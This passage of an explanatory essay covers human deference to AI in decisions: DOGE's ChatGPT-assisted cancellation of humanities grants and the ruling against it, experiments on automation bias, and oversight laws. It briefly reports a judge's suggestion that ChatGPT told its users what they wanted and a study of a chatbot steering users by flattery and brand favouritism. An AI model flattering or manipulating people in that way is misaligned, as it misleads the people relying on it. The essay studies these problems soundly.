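That figure covers only the answers that favoured termination. DOGE labelled 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI and cancelled several hundred others without that label, so a "No" from ChatGPT evidently gave a grant little protection. Read literally, McDonald's email asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationales showed no connection with DEI. These would include any that ChatGPT had cleared, so McDonald was unknowingly asking DOGE to respect ChatGPT's negative answers, but the men who had chosen to use ChatGPT refused.

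Fox and Cavanaugh used the answers that supported what they already wanted to do, which resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in one of their Dutch experiments. On 12 March, before he and Fox had seen the staff's ratings, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and suggested that the government could presumably claw back the unspent money. Fox also testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's classification of particular grants. One was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. He considered the documentary DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

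ChatGPT probably influenced which grants received the DEI label. It also made the lists look as though someone had considered each project. But DOGE might well have cancelled nearly the same grants without it, using Fox's keywords or the date of each award.

Fox and Cavanaugh may have been complying in advance with the president. Nobody in the White House seems to have told them which humanities projects to cancel, so they had to guess what the administration would want. Wolfson testified that they extended the review beyond DEI to any grants that "didn't fit the priorities of the new administration". The government could reply that the February order called for cuts that advanced the president's policies, so they were only obeying a broad instruction. Their own preferences also played a part, since Fox admitted that labels such as "Craziest Grants" reflected his and Cavanaugh's "subjective"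 views. As with the neighbours in Snyder's history, it is difficult to tell how far they were guessing at an authority's wishes and how far they welcomed the opportunity.

### Did ChatGPT supply what its users wanted?

Judge McMahon also wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied those reasons to please them. If so, Fox would have received his own expectations back as if they were an outside assessment.

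The evidence for this is that many of the rationales make no sense. But the wording of the question could explain them just as well, since almost any project about history or culture relates to DEI "at all" if DEI is not defined. ChatGPT also did not agree every time, as it answered "No" for the West Texas veterans project. And if Fox started a new conversation for each description, ChatGPT had no earlier requests from which to infer a pattern.

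Researchers could test McMahon's suggestion by giving the chatbot the same descriptions and definition of DEI in two prompts, one saying that the user hopes to save the grants and the other that the user hopes to cancel them. If the share of "Yes" answers were higher when the user wanted cancellations, the chatbot would be responding to the user's wishes as well as to the projects.

### The ruling on responsibility for AI output

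The government argued that the terminations lawfully carried out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. According to McMahon's summary, it also argued that if grants had been classified by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done it, not the government. The government said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions, and Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

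McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, decided what to look for and adopted the answers without meaningful review. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". When the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, the judge held, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a brief.

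The court therefore did not need to decide whether Fox trusted ChatGPT or merely found it convenient. The government would have been just as responsible if he had believed that the software knew better than he did. The accuracy of the labels did not matter either, because a grant labeled DEI was marked for termination whether or not the label was correct. More careful checking would not have made the terminations lawful if officials had still canceled grants for the same reasons, because those reasons were unconstitutional.

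McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because they punished recipients for viewpoints the government disliked. The judge also found that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants by characteristics such as race, religion and sex, and that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants. The order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and forbids it to act on them, but does not require it to pay the money immediately.

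The ruling may not be final. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. In August 2025, the plaintiffs filed a separate appeal over NEH's closed offices and programmes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

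In ruling on both the First Amendment and equal protection claims, McMahon rejected the attempt to blame ChatGPT, so a reversal on equal protection alone would leave the First Amendment reasoning on that point in place. The finding that DOGE lacked authority does not depend on ChatGPT and would apply equally if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves.

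## Ways of organising decisions that protect independent judgement

The two men who chose ChatGPT could also overrule the chairman, so a better way of presenting its answers would not have saved the humanities grants. Procedures help when an organisation wants its staff to think for themselves, but even then each one addresses only some of the reasons people defer. If a caseworker writes down her opinion before she sees a score, the score is less likely to influence it, but she may still be afraid to act on her opinion.

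Plausible ideas also often fail when researchers test them. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to make people rely on AI more appropriately helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's output appears

Cognitive forcing means adding a step to a decision to interrupt quick thinking, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. One version requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This addresses automation bias, because people who have already assessed the case have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

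In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered first, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion or had to click to see it.

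| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited most. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

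A newer experiment directly tested the order of judgement and advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice. In one of the misleading scenarios, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement and call on students at random. Participants chose a plan and a reason for it, and Yan counted an answer as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices.

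| | Own judgement first | AI advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct despite misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct with sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first substantially protected against bad advice. When the advice was good, judging first did not significantly lower the odds of a correct answer, although the data are compatible with anything from 40% lower odds to 13% higher.

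The first answers also show how often the advice changed someone's mind. Participants who judged first abandoned a correct answer in only 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice, so many of those who ended up agreeing with that advice had been wrong before they saw it. When the advice was sound, they corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after people saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6 points.

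Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's recommendation when it matched their own judgement. A caseworker who has already written "pay" may dismiss a high score that should have made her look again.

Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, cites research by Vejandla and colleagues in which it did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions the fatigue doctors develop when they see too many alerts.

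The participants in these experiments had little reason to hide their opinions, so the results concern deference rather than anticipatory compliance. In an office, recording people's first judgements would make hidden disagreement easier to find, but it would not make people more willing to disagree openly.

### Information without a recommendation

An AI system can also present facts and leave the conclusion to staff. They then have less to treat as an order, and there is no recommendation on file that an auditor could fault them for rejecting.

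The best evidence for having AI systems flag cases without recommending a response comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

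Leaving out the recommendation may also make the system less useful. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers who treat injured children. For each of 12 simulated patients, participants heard a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to decide on treatment, including whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support for some patients. For others, an AI display summarised the information as it came in, and for the rest it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

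| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information against no AI | 1.26 times | 0.79–1.98 | No |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 times | 1.21–2.70 | Yes |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 times | 0.96–2.14 | No |

Only the display with recommendations was clearly better than no AI. But given the last row, the experiment did not establish that recommendations help more than the information alone. In 134 of the 408 decisions made with the recommendation display, participants moved on before the recommendation appeared, so recommendations cannot explain the whole improvement. Participants were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they were not simply copying it.

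Since the recommendation came last, many participants used it to check an opinion they had already formed. Fifteen decisions changed from wrong to right after a correct recommendation, and two changed to a wrong answer after an incorrect one. Experts in an emergency therefore seem able to benefit from a recommendation without giving up their own judgement, at least when they receive it after they have begun to think.

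A benefits office would find it hard to remove the recommendation completely. Under the office's guidance, a score of 82 is only information, but the caseworker reads it as an instruction to suspend. The office could replace the score with specific facts, such as "the payslip and the bank statement show different employers". She would then know what to check, but if the software lists problems only for claims it rates as risky, she may soon learn to treat any list as a high score.

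### Explanations and warnings

Adding an explanation to a recommendation lets people check the reasoning, but checking takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which improves simply because explanations are present.

Suppose a score of 82 comes with the explanation "irregular bank deposits". The bank statement would show that the deposits are repayments from the claimant's sister, but the caseworker does not open it. Because the score came with an explanation, she trusts the next score a little more, even though the explanation did not help her find the error.

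*Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. Other studies have found that explanations help, and a meta-analysis cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that they had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI. Differences in people's expertise and knowledge of AI may help to explain these conflicting results. Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of automation bias emphasises both factors as well as the explanations themselves, according to Raees and Papangelis. For example, an explanation may simply reassure a new caseworker even if an experienced one could test it in a minute.

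Warnings against biased advice have worked somewhat better in recent tests. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers described the AI as wrong 20% of the time than when they described it as right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third, people with AI support made more errors than people without it, despite the warning.

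*AI Watchdog* tested warnings shown during conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation while steering them with flattery, favouritism toward a brand and other manipulative techniques. Participants who saw no warning followed 71.7% of its suggestions, while those warned at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. The warned participants were no better at identifying the manipulation, so they may have become more cautious in general. They also had nothing to lose by resisting, whereas a caseworker who knows that an AI's scores can be wrong may still fear the consequences of ignoring one.

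### Planting known errors

At many airports, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, which is known as threat image projection. The screener then learns whether she caught the fake weapon. Managers use the results to measure how carefully staff are looking, because real weapons are too rare to provide that measure.

People become careless when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of sensible scores may likewise stop looking for a bad one.

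A benefits office could insert invented claims with deliberately wrong scores. This addresses complacency, and it may reduce the fear of blame too, because following the score is no longer always the safe choice. It also allows the office to estimate how many real errors its staff miss:

real errors ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and 24 real ones, the software probably made about 40 real errors, of which staff missed about 16. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which would mean 31 to 62 real errors. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

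Too many planted errors could make staff distrust a good system. Mastrianni and colleagues limited the number of wrong recommendations in their experiment for this reason. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards. Staff may also start to override scores because they suspect a test. They would then be complying in advance with what they think the people who plant the errors want.

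If a caseworker does not report a planted error, the office cannot tell whether she failed to notice it or noticed and kept quiet. To find out, it would need to know what she thought before she saw the score. Researchers often give participants deliberately wrong AI advice to measure reliance. Planting errors in daily work to keep people checking is a method taken from security screening, and it has not been tested as a remedy for anticipatory compliance with AI.

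### Equalising the burden

Most offices require staff to explain why they overrode an AI system, but not why they agreed with it. An office could ask for the same explanation in both cases, and promise not to penalise anyone for an honest override that turns out to be wrong. Staff would then have less reason to agree with the system just to avoid paperwork or blame.

Promising the same blame for wrongly following the system as for wrongly overriding it probably matters more than requiring the same explanation for both choices. In the blame model, a caseworker who had to be 92% sure before overriding would still have to be 83% sure if both choices needed the same explanation, but only 50% sure if both mistakes also brought the same blame.

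Staff will face equal blame for wrongly overriding an AI system's score and wrongly following it only if both kinds of decision are equally likely to be reviewed. Suppose an office reviews all 30 of its overrides each month but only 1% of the 970 decisions that followed the score. Reviewers will see every mistaken override but, on average, only 1% of mistaken agreements. Reviewing a tenth of each group would remove this difference, but would take about 100 reviews a month instead of about 40.

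There is better evidence that people worry about this than that the remedy works. Doctors interviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues feared legal trouble if they disagreed with a recommendation that remained in the patient's records. A surgical resident in the experiment said they might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in real practice, because they assumed it had learned from the best standard of care. That fear mixes deference to expertise with worry about the consequences. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European viewpoint article from October 2026, suggests that concern about defending a decision may increase deference, but notes that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry.

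Required explanations can also become a formality. A caseworker who must justify every agreement with a score will soon paste in a stock sentence, such as "score consistent with file". In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, warnings no longer had a detectable benefit when participants also had to write a reply. One untested explanation in the paper is that people used the writing to rationalise what they already wanted to do. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

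Aviation offers a model for protecting people who make honest mistakes. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule and promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. The protection excludes deliberate violations and crimes. An office that adopted it would need limits too, since a caseworker who overrides high scores only for claimants with Dutch names may sincerely believe she is using her judgement. No experiment on anticipatory compliance with AI appears to have tested equal justification or this kind of protection.

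### Dissent channels and waiting periods

Some of what staff know about a system concerns patterns across many decisions. A caseworker who suspects that the software penalises people for moving house, for example, needs a way to report that pattern.

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, proposes a theory of why employees often keep such knowledge to themselves. In their theory, managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that they know best, build organisations with few ways to pass bad news upward. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. In a later study, Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

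The belief that reporting is risky and the belief that it is pointless need different remedies. An anonymous channel makes reporting safer, but a caseworker who thinks reporting is pointless will still not use it. She might if the office published each concern about the software with a reply and a note of what had changed. Anonymity also makes complaints harder to investigate, because a technician looking into the one about house moves cannot ask the caseworker who made it which claims she had in mind.

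Airlines have trained crews to speak up since around 1980. In 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was occupied with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not press the point hard enough. The training, called crew resource management, teaches junior crew to state a concern clearly and repeat it more firmly, and teaches captains to invite such challenges. In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of the training. They found that crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but could not establish that it made flying safer.

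Unlike a captain, a risk score can't respond to an objection. Even so, people may find software easier to contradict than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers of breast scans were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a human, with roughly twice the odds of a correct final decision. Facing the people who support the software may be harder. Some participants in the trauma experiment worried that their team would distrust them if they ignored a recommendation. Speaking-up training for an office with AI would therefore have to include the managers who bought the system, and nobody seems to have tested whether such training reduces anticipatory compliance.

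A waiting period between the score and the decision is meant to prevent hasty decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second delay as one of several designs that together reduced over-reliance, but their delay came before the suggestion, when participants could form their own view. A delay afterwards may achieve less if people spend it on other claims. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust.

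Waiting also does little for someone who already knows what she thinks, as the chairman of the humanities endowment did. A waiting period would be more useful if it let someone else contribute. If suspensions took effect after three days, for example, a second caseworker could read the file without seeing the score, or the claimant could send a missing document. But some fraudulent payments would go out in the meantime. Waiting periods of this length are untested as protection against anticipatory compliance with AI.

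### Comparing first and final judgements in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office processes 1,000 claims a month. For each one, the caseworker reads the file and records "pay" or "suspend". The computer locks her answer before showing her the AI system's score, and she then makes the final decision. Afterwards, she answers a question about what she now thinks should happen, regardless of what the office expects. An outside auditor holds these answers, and managers see only office-wide totals.

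At the end of the month, the auditor compares the answers. In this invented example, a high score favours suspension and a low score favours payment.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200 | 800 |
| First judgement went against the score | 120 | 60 |
| Changed her mind after seeing the score | 45 | 36 |
| Still disagreed | 75 | 24 |
| Overrode the score | 50 | 22 |
| Followed the score despite disagreeing | 25 | 2 |

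The override rate is 7.2%, which does not reveal the problem. Comparing first and final decisions shows that 70 claims with high scores went from "pay" to "suspend", but that figure combines 45 changes of mind with 25 cases of suppressed disagreement. The number to watch is the share of continuing disagreements on which staff did not act:

followed despite disagreeing / still disagreed

This share is 25 out of 75 (33%) for high scores and 2 out of 24 (8%) for low scores. Staff who saw the software as an authority would presumably suppress their disagreements whether the score was high or low. If they mostly do so when the alternative is to pay a claim with a high score, they are more likely to be avoiding blame for a fraudulent payment, and equalising the burden would be a sensible remedy.

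Research on breast imaging shows why the final question is necessary. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists classified how suspicious an image looked and separately chose the patient's treatment plan. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they still classified some images correctly, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. They combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. The paper's interpretation is that the trainees gave up control over the decision. They may also have thought that the AI had information about the patient's risk that the image did not show, and the only way to find out would be to ask them.

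The office should also ask caseworkers why they made a change. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that trainees who changed their classification of a breast image gave a fairly even mixture of reasons, either that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked or that they trusted it more than themselves. A caseworker's form would also need an option for changes she made because she thought the office expected them.

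Next, reviewers who have not seen the scores should examine some of the claims. If 30 of the 45 changes of mind were right, the score is mostly helping. If 18 of the 25 claims that staff suspended against their own judgement were valid, staff's silence is harming claimants. Without this check, the office might discourage useful changes of mind along with harmful silence.

Staff's first judgements may change over time. This month they agree with the score on 82% of the 1,000 claims. If agreement rises to 93% within half a year, staff may have learned from the software, or they may be guessing the score to look competent, perhaps without realising it. Vicente and Matute cite a case in which clinicians seem to have gradually absorbed the criteria of an AI model they used. In their own earlier experiment, people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its mistakes after they stopped working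 with it.

The office can test for guessing by telling caseworkers at random, before they open a file, whether the claim will receive a score. If they record "suspend" more often, or ask for more bank statements, when they expect a score, this would be direct evidence of anticipatory compliance, because the expectation changed their conduct before any score appeared.

At two extra minutes per claim, the procedure would take the office about 33 hours a month. Applying it to a random 200 claims would take less than seven hours, but the auditor would then expect to find only about five suppressed disagreements, too few to distinguish a real increase from chance. A small office would have to combine several months of results before drawing conclusions. Its staff would also have to trust the auditor from the start, because a caseworker who fears that her manager will see her answers has good reason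 to write that she agrees.

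## Laws and liability rules on human review

Several laws require or reward putting a person between an automated system and a decision. Legislators seem to have written them mainly with absent or careless reviewers in mind. They are harder to apply to a caseworker who reads the file, disagrees with the score and follows it anyway. No law requires an office to record what its staff think before and after they see a score.

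### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The person can then usually give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

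Guidance issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 says that an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve" on every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what information the agency held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its method. It kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

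The court disagreed, holding that calculating a credit score can count as a "decision" and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It also held that the result significantly affected the woman, because the German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". An agency that calculates a score therefore makes an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA could avoid the rules by describing its score as preparation for the bank's decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

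The ruling does not require that anyone ordered the banks to follow the score, so Article 22 can cover deference that nobody ordered. But its conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. That finding concerns the score's influence, not the reasons for it. The refusals would have been the same whether loan officers agreed with the score, trusted it blindly or feared their managers.

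The test could therefore miss an office with anticipatory compliance and apply to one without it. In the earlier example of comparing first and final judgements, caseworkers suspended 150 of 200 claims with high scores, 25 of them against their own judgement. That rate, 75%, is probably not "almost all". An office whose staff sincerely agreed with 196 of 200 high scores would be much closer to the banks in the SCHUFA case, even though none of its staff had suppressed an opinion. That outcome is defensible in a law that protects people from automated decisions whatever the staff believe, but it makes Article 22 a poor tool against anticipatory compliance.

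It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an office that calculates its own scores, because the court relied partly on the problems that arise when one organisation calculates the score and another makes the decision. Even where Article 22 applies, the remedy may be another human reviewer, who can defer to the score just as easily.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations judging this must consider how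 far the decision was based on profiling. The government can define the phrase further by regulation. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

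Suppose software at a Californian warehouse recommends dismissing a worker for low productivity. A supervisor who clicks "confirm" without opening the worker's record fails this test. Another supervisor reads the record and concludes that the recommendation is wrong because a broken scanner explains the low figures. She dismisses the worker anyway because she expects her director to want it. She appears to pass, since she understood the output, analysed the other evidence and had the authority to decide. She would probably count as meaningfully involved in Britain too.

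A lawyer could argue that a supervisor who expects punishment for overriding the software has no real authority. The lawyer would need evidence of what she expected, such as a message from the director or how a colleague was treated after overriding it. Without such evidence, these tests work much better for automation bias than for anticipatory compliance.

### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

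The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders, schools and benefits offices use. *Article 14* (European Commission consolidated text) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stop the system and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

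Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the Act places the duty to address this bias on the wrong organisation, the provider, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer that uses the system controls workload, training and many other causes of over-reliance. Article 26 separately requires these employers, called deployers, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read it as covering it.

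They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty through notification alone, for instance by adding a paragraph about bias to the manual. They think Article 14 requires measures that work, because it says oversight must be effective. But a provider trying to avoid fines might design a system that encourages people to override it too often, and the extra errors would harm deployers and the people they make decisions about.

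Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad decision seldom shows that a reviewer was biased, and recreating the working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the time stamps on decisions. A caseworker who approved a 30-page file after eight seconds almost certainly did not read it, but one who spent 20 minutes on it and then suppressed her disagreement would appear to have reviewed it properly.

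Bias toward software can be hard to identify when there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's standard, but an overseer might reasonably consider the result fair with so few candidates. If she accepts the list, an expert could not easily tell whether she was biased toward the software or disagreed with the standard.

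These questions are theoretical for now because Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act classifies by their use, such as hiring or public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply.

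The same regulation weakened organisations' duty, already in force, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to "take measures to support" this knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but it does not protect her if she does. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires companies such as Uber to have people oversee their automated decisions about workers, and to protect those overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing that job. This directly addresses the fear of blame, but the directive covers only digital labour platforms. An overseer who expects to be passed over for promotion may also doubt that she could prove why.

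| Law | What it requires of human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence over the decision, unless an exception applies | In force since 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards for automated decisions | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Understanding, analysis and authority, or notice and other duties | Compliance required from 1 January 2027 |
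| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand and override the system, and awareness of automation bias | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Competent overseers with protection from reprisals | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that nearly all depend on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggested that they mostly cannot. Green concluded that the policies create "a false sense of security" and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. The policies also help agencies and software companies avoid accountability, because each can blame the human who approved the decision.

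Suppose the director of a benefits office would not dare let software suspend payments on its own. If a caseworker has to confirm each suspension, the director can present the software as merely advisory, which makes it harder for critics to object. But if the caseworker confirms nearly every suspension, claimants are hardly better off than under full automation, and the caseworker becomes the person to blame. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the University of Michigan's Ford School quotes Green on one reason overseers approve so much: they are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

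Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using it is appropriate at all and that evidence supports any human oversight it plans. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

An office could test its software on 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. If the software alone made 90 errors and caseworkers who reviewed its output made 100, the office could not defend the review as a way to improve accuracy. It might still defend the review on other grounds, such as claimants' right to have a person consider their hardship.

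However, a trial like this could easily miss anticipatory compliance. Caseworkers who know they are handling old claims have no reason to fear an auditor or guess what their manager wants. They might correct 50 errors in the trial and only 20 once the system is in use. Convincing evidence would have to come partly from a pilot under normal working conditions, with some way of learning what staff privately thought.

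The general assumption that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too strong. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline resisted many of their tool's wrong scores, while most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made decisions worse by overriding a points system. This variation supports Green's demand for evidence in each case more than the pessimism behind that demand.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but notes that democracies have long faced this problem with officials. Democracies limit terms of office, divide power, require officials to give reasons and let courts review what they do, rather than wait for trustworthy people. Laux proposes that organisations build similar distrust into the oversight of AI.

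In a benefits office, this might mean that caseworkers take turns as reviewers, two people decide the most serious cases, and an outside body can examine their reasons. The AI Act already requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. However, the Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match could do great harm.

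An advantage of Laux's approach is that an organisation can use it after adopting a system, when Green's initial test is over. But the principles come from political theory, and their record in democratic government does not show that they would work on a caseworker who is given a risk score. Two reviewers who fear the same manager may both keep quiet, and rotation could remove people just as they learn where the software goes wrong. A government could adopt both proposals, using Green's test to decide whether to introduce a system and Laux's checks once it is in use.

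### How liability could push reviewers either way

Rules about who is liable for a mistake may influence reviewers more than rules about what they should be aware of. In the blame model used earlier, a caseworker weighs the blame for a wrong override (Bo), the blame for wrongly following the system (Bf) and the effort of justifying an override (c). Liability rules change these values. The numbers below are invented.

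| Rule | Bo | Bf | c | How sure she must be to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
| Duty to follow an accurate system | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | She never overrides |
| Safe harbour for reasoned overrides | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| The same, with longer written reasons | 2 | 2 | 2 | She never overrides |
| Organisation liable, equal review of all decisions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

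Courts could create a duty to follow accurate systems without new legislation. They generally judge negligence by what a reasonable professional would have done, so if a diagnostic AI clearly outperforms doctors, ignoring it may come to seem unreasonable. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned of this in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). The mock jurors who blamed radiologists more for contradicting a correct AI may already think this way.

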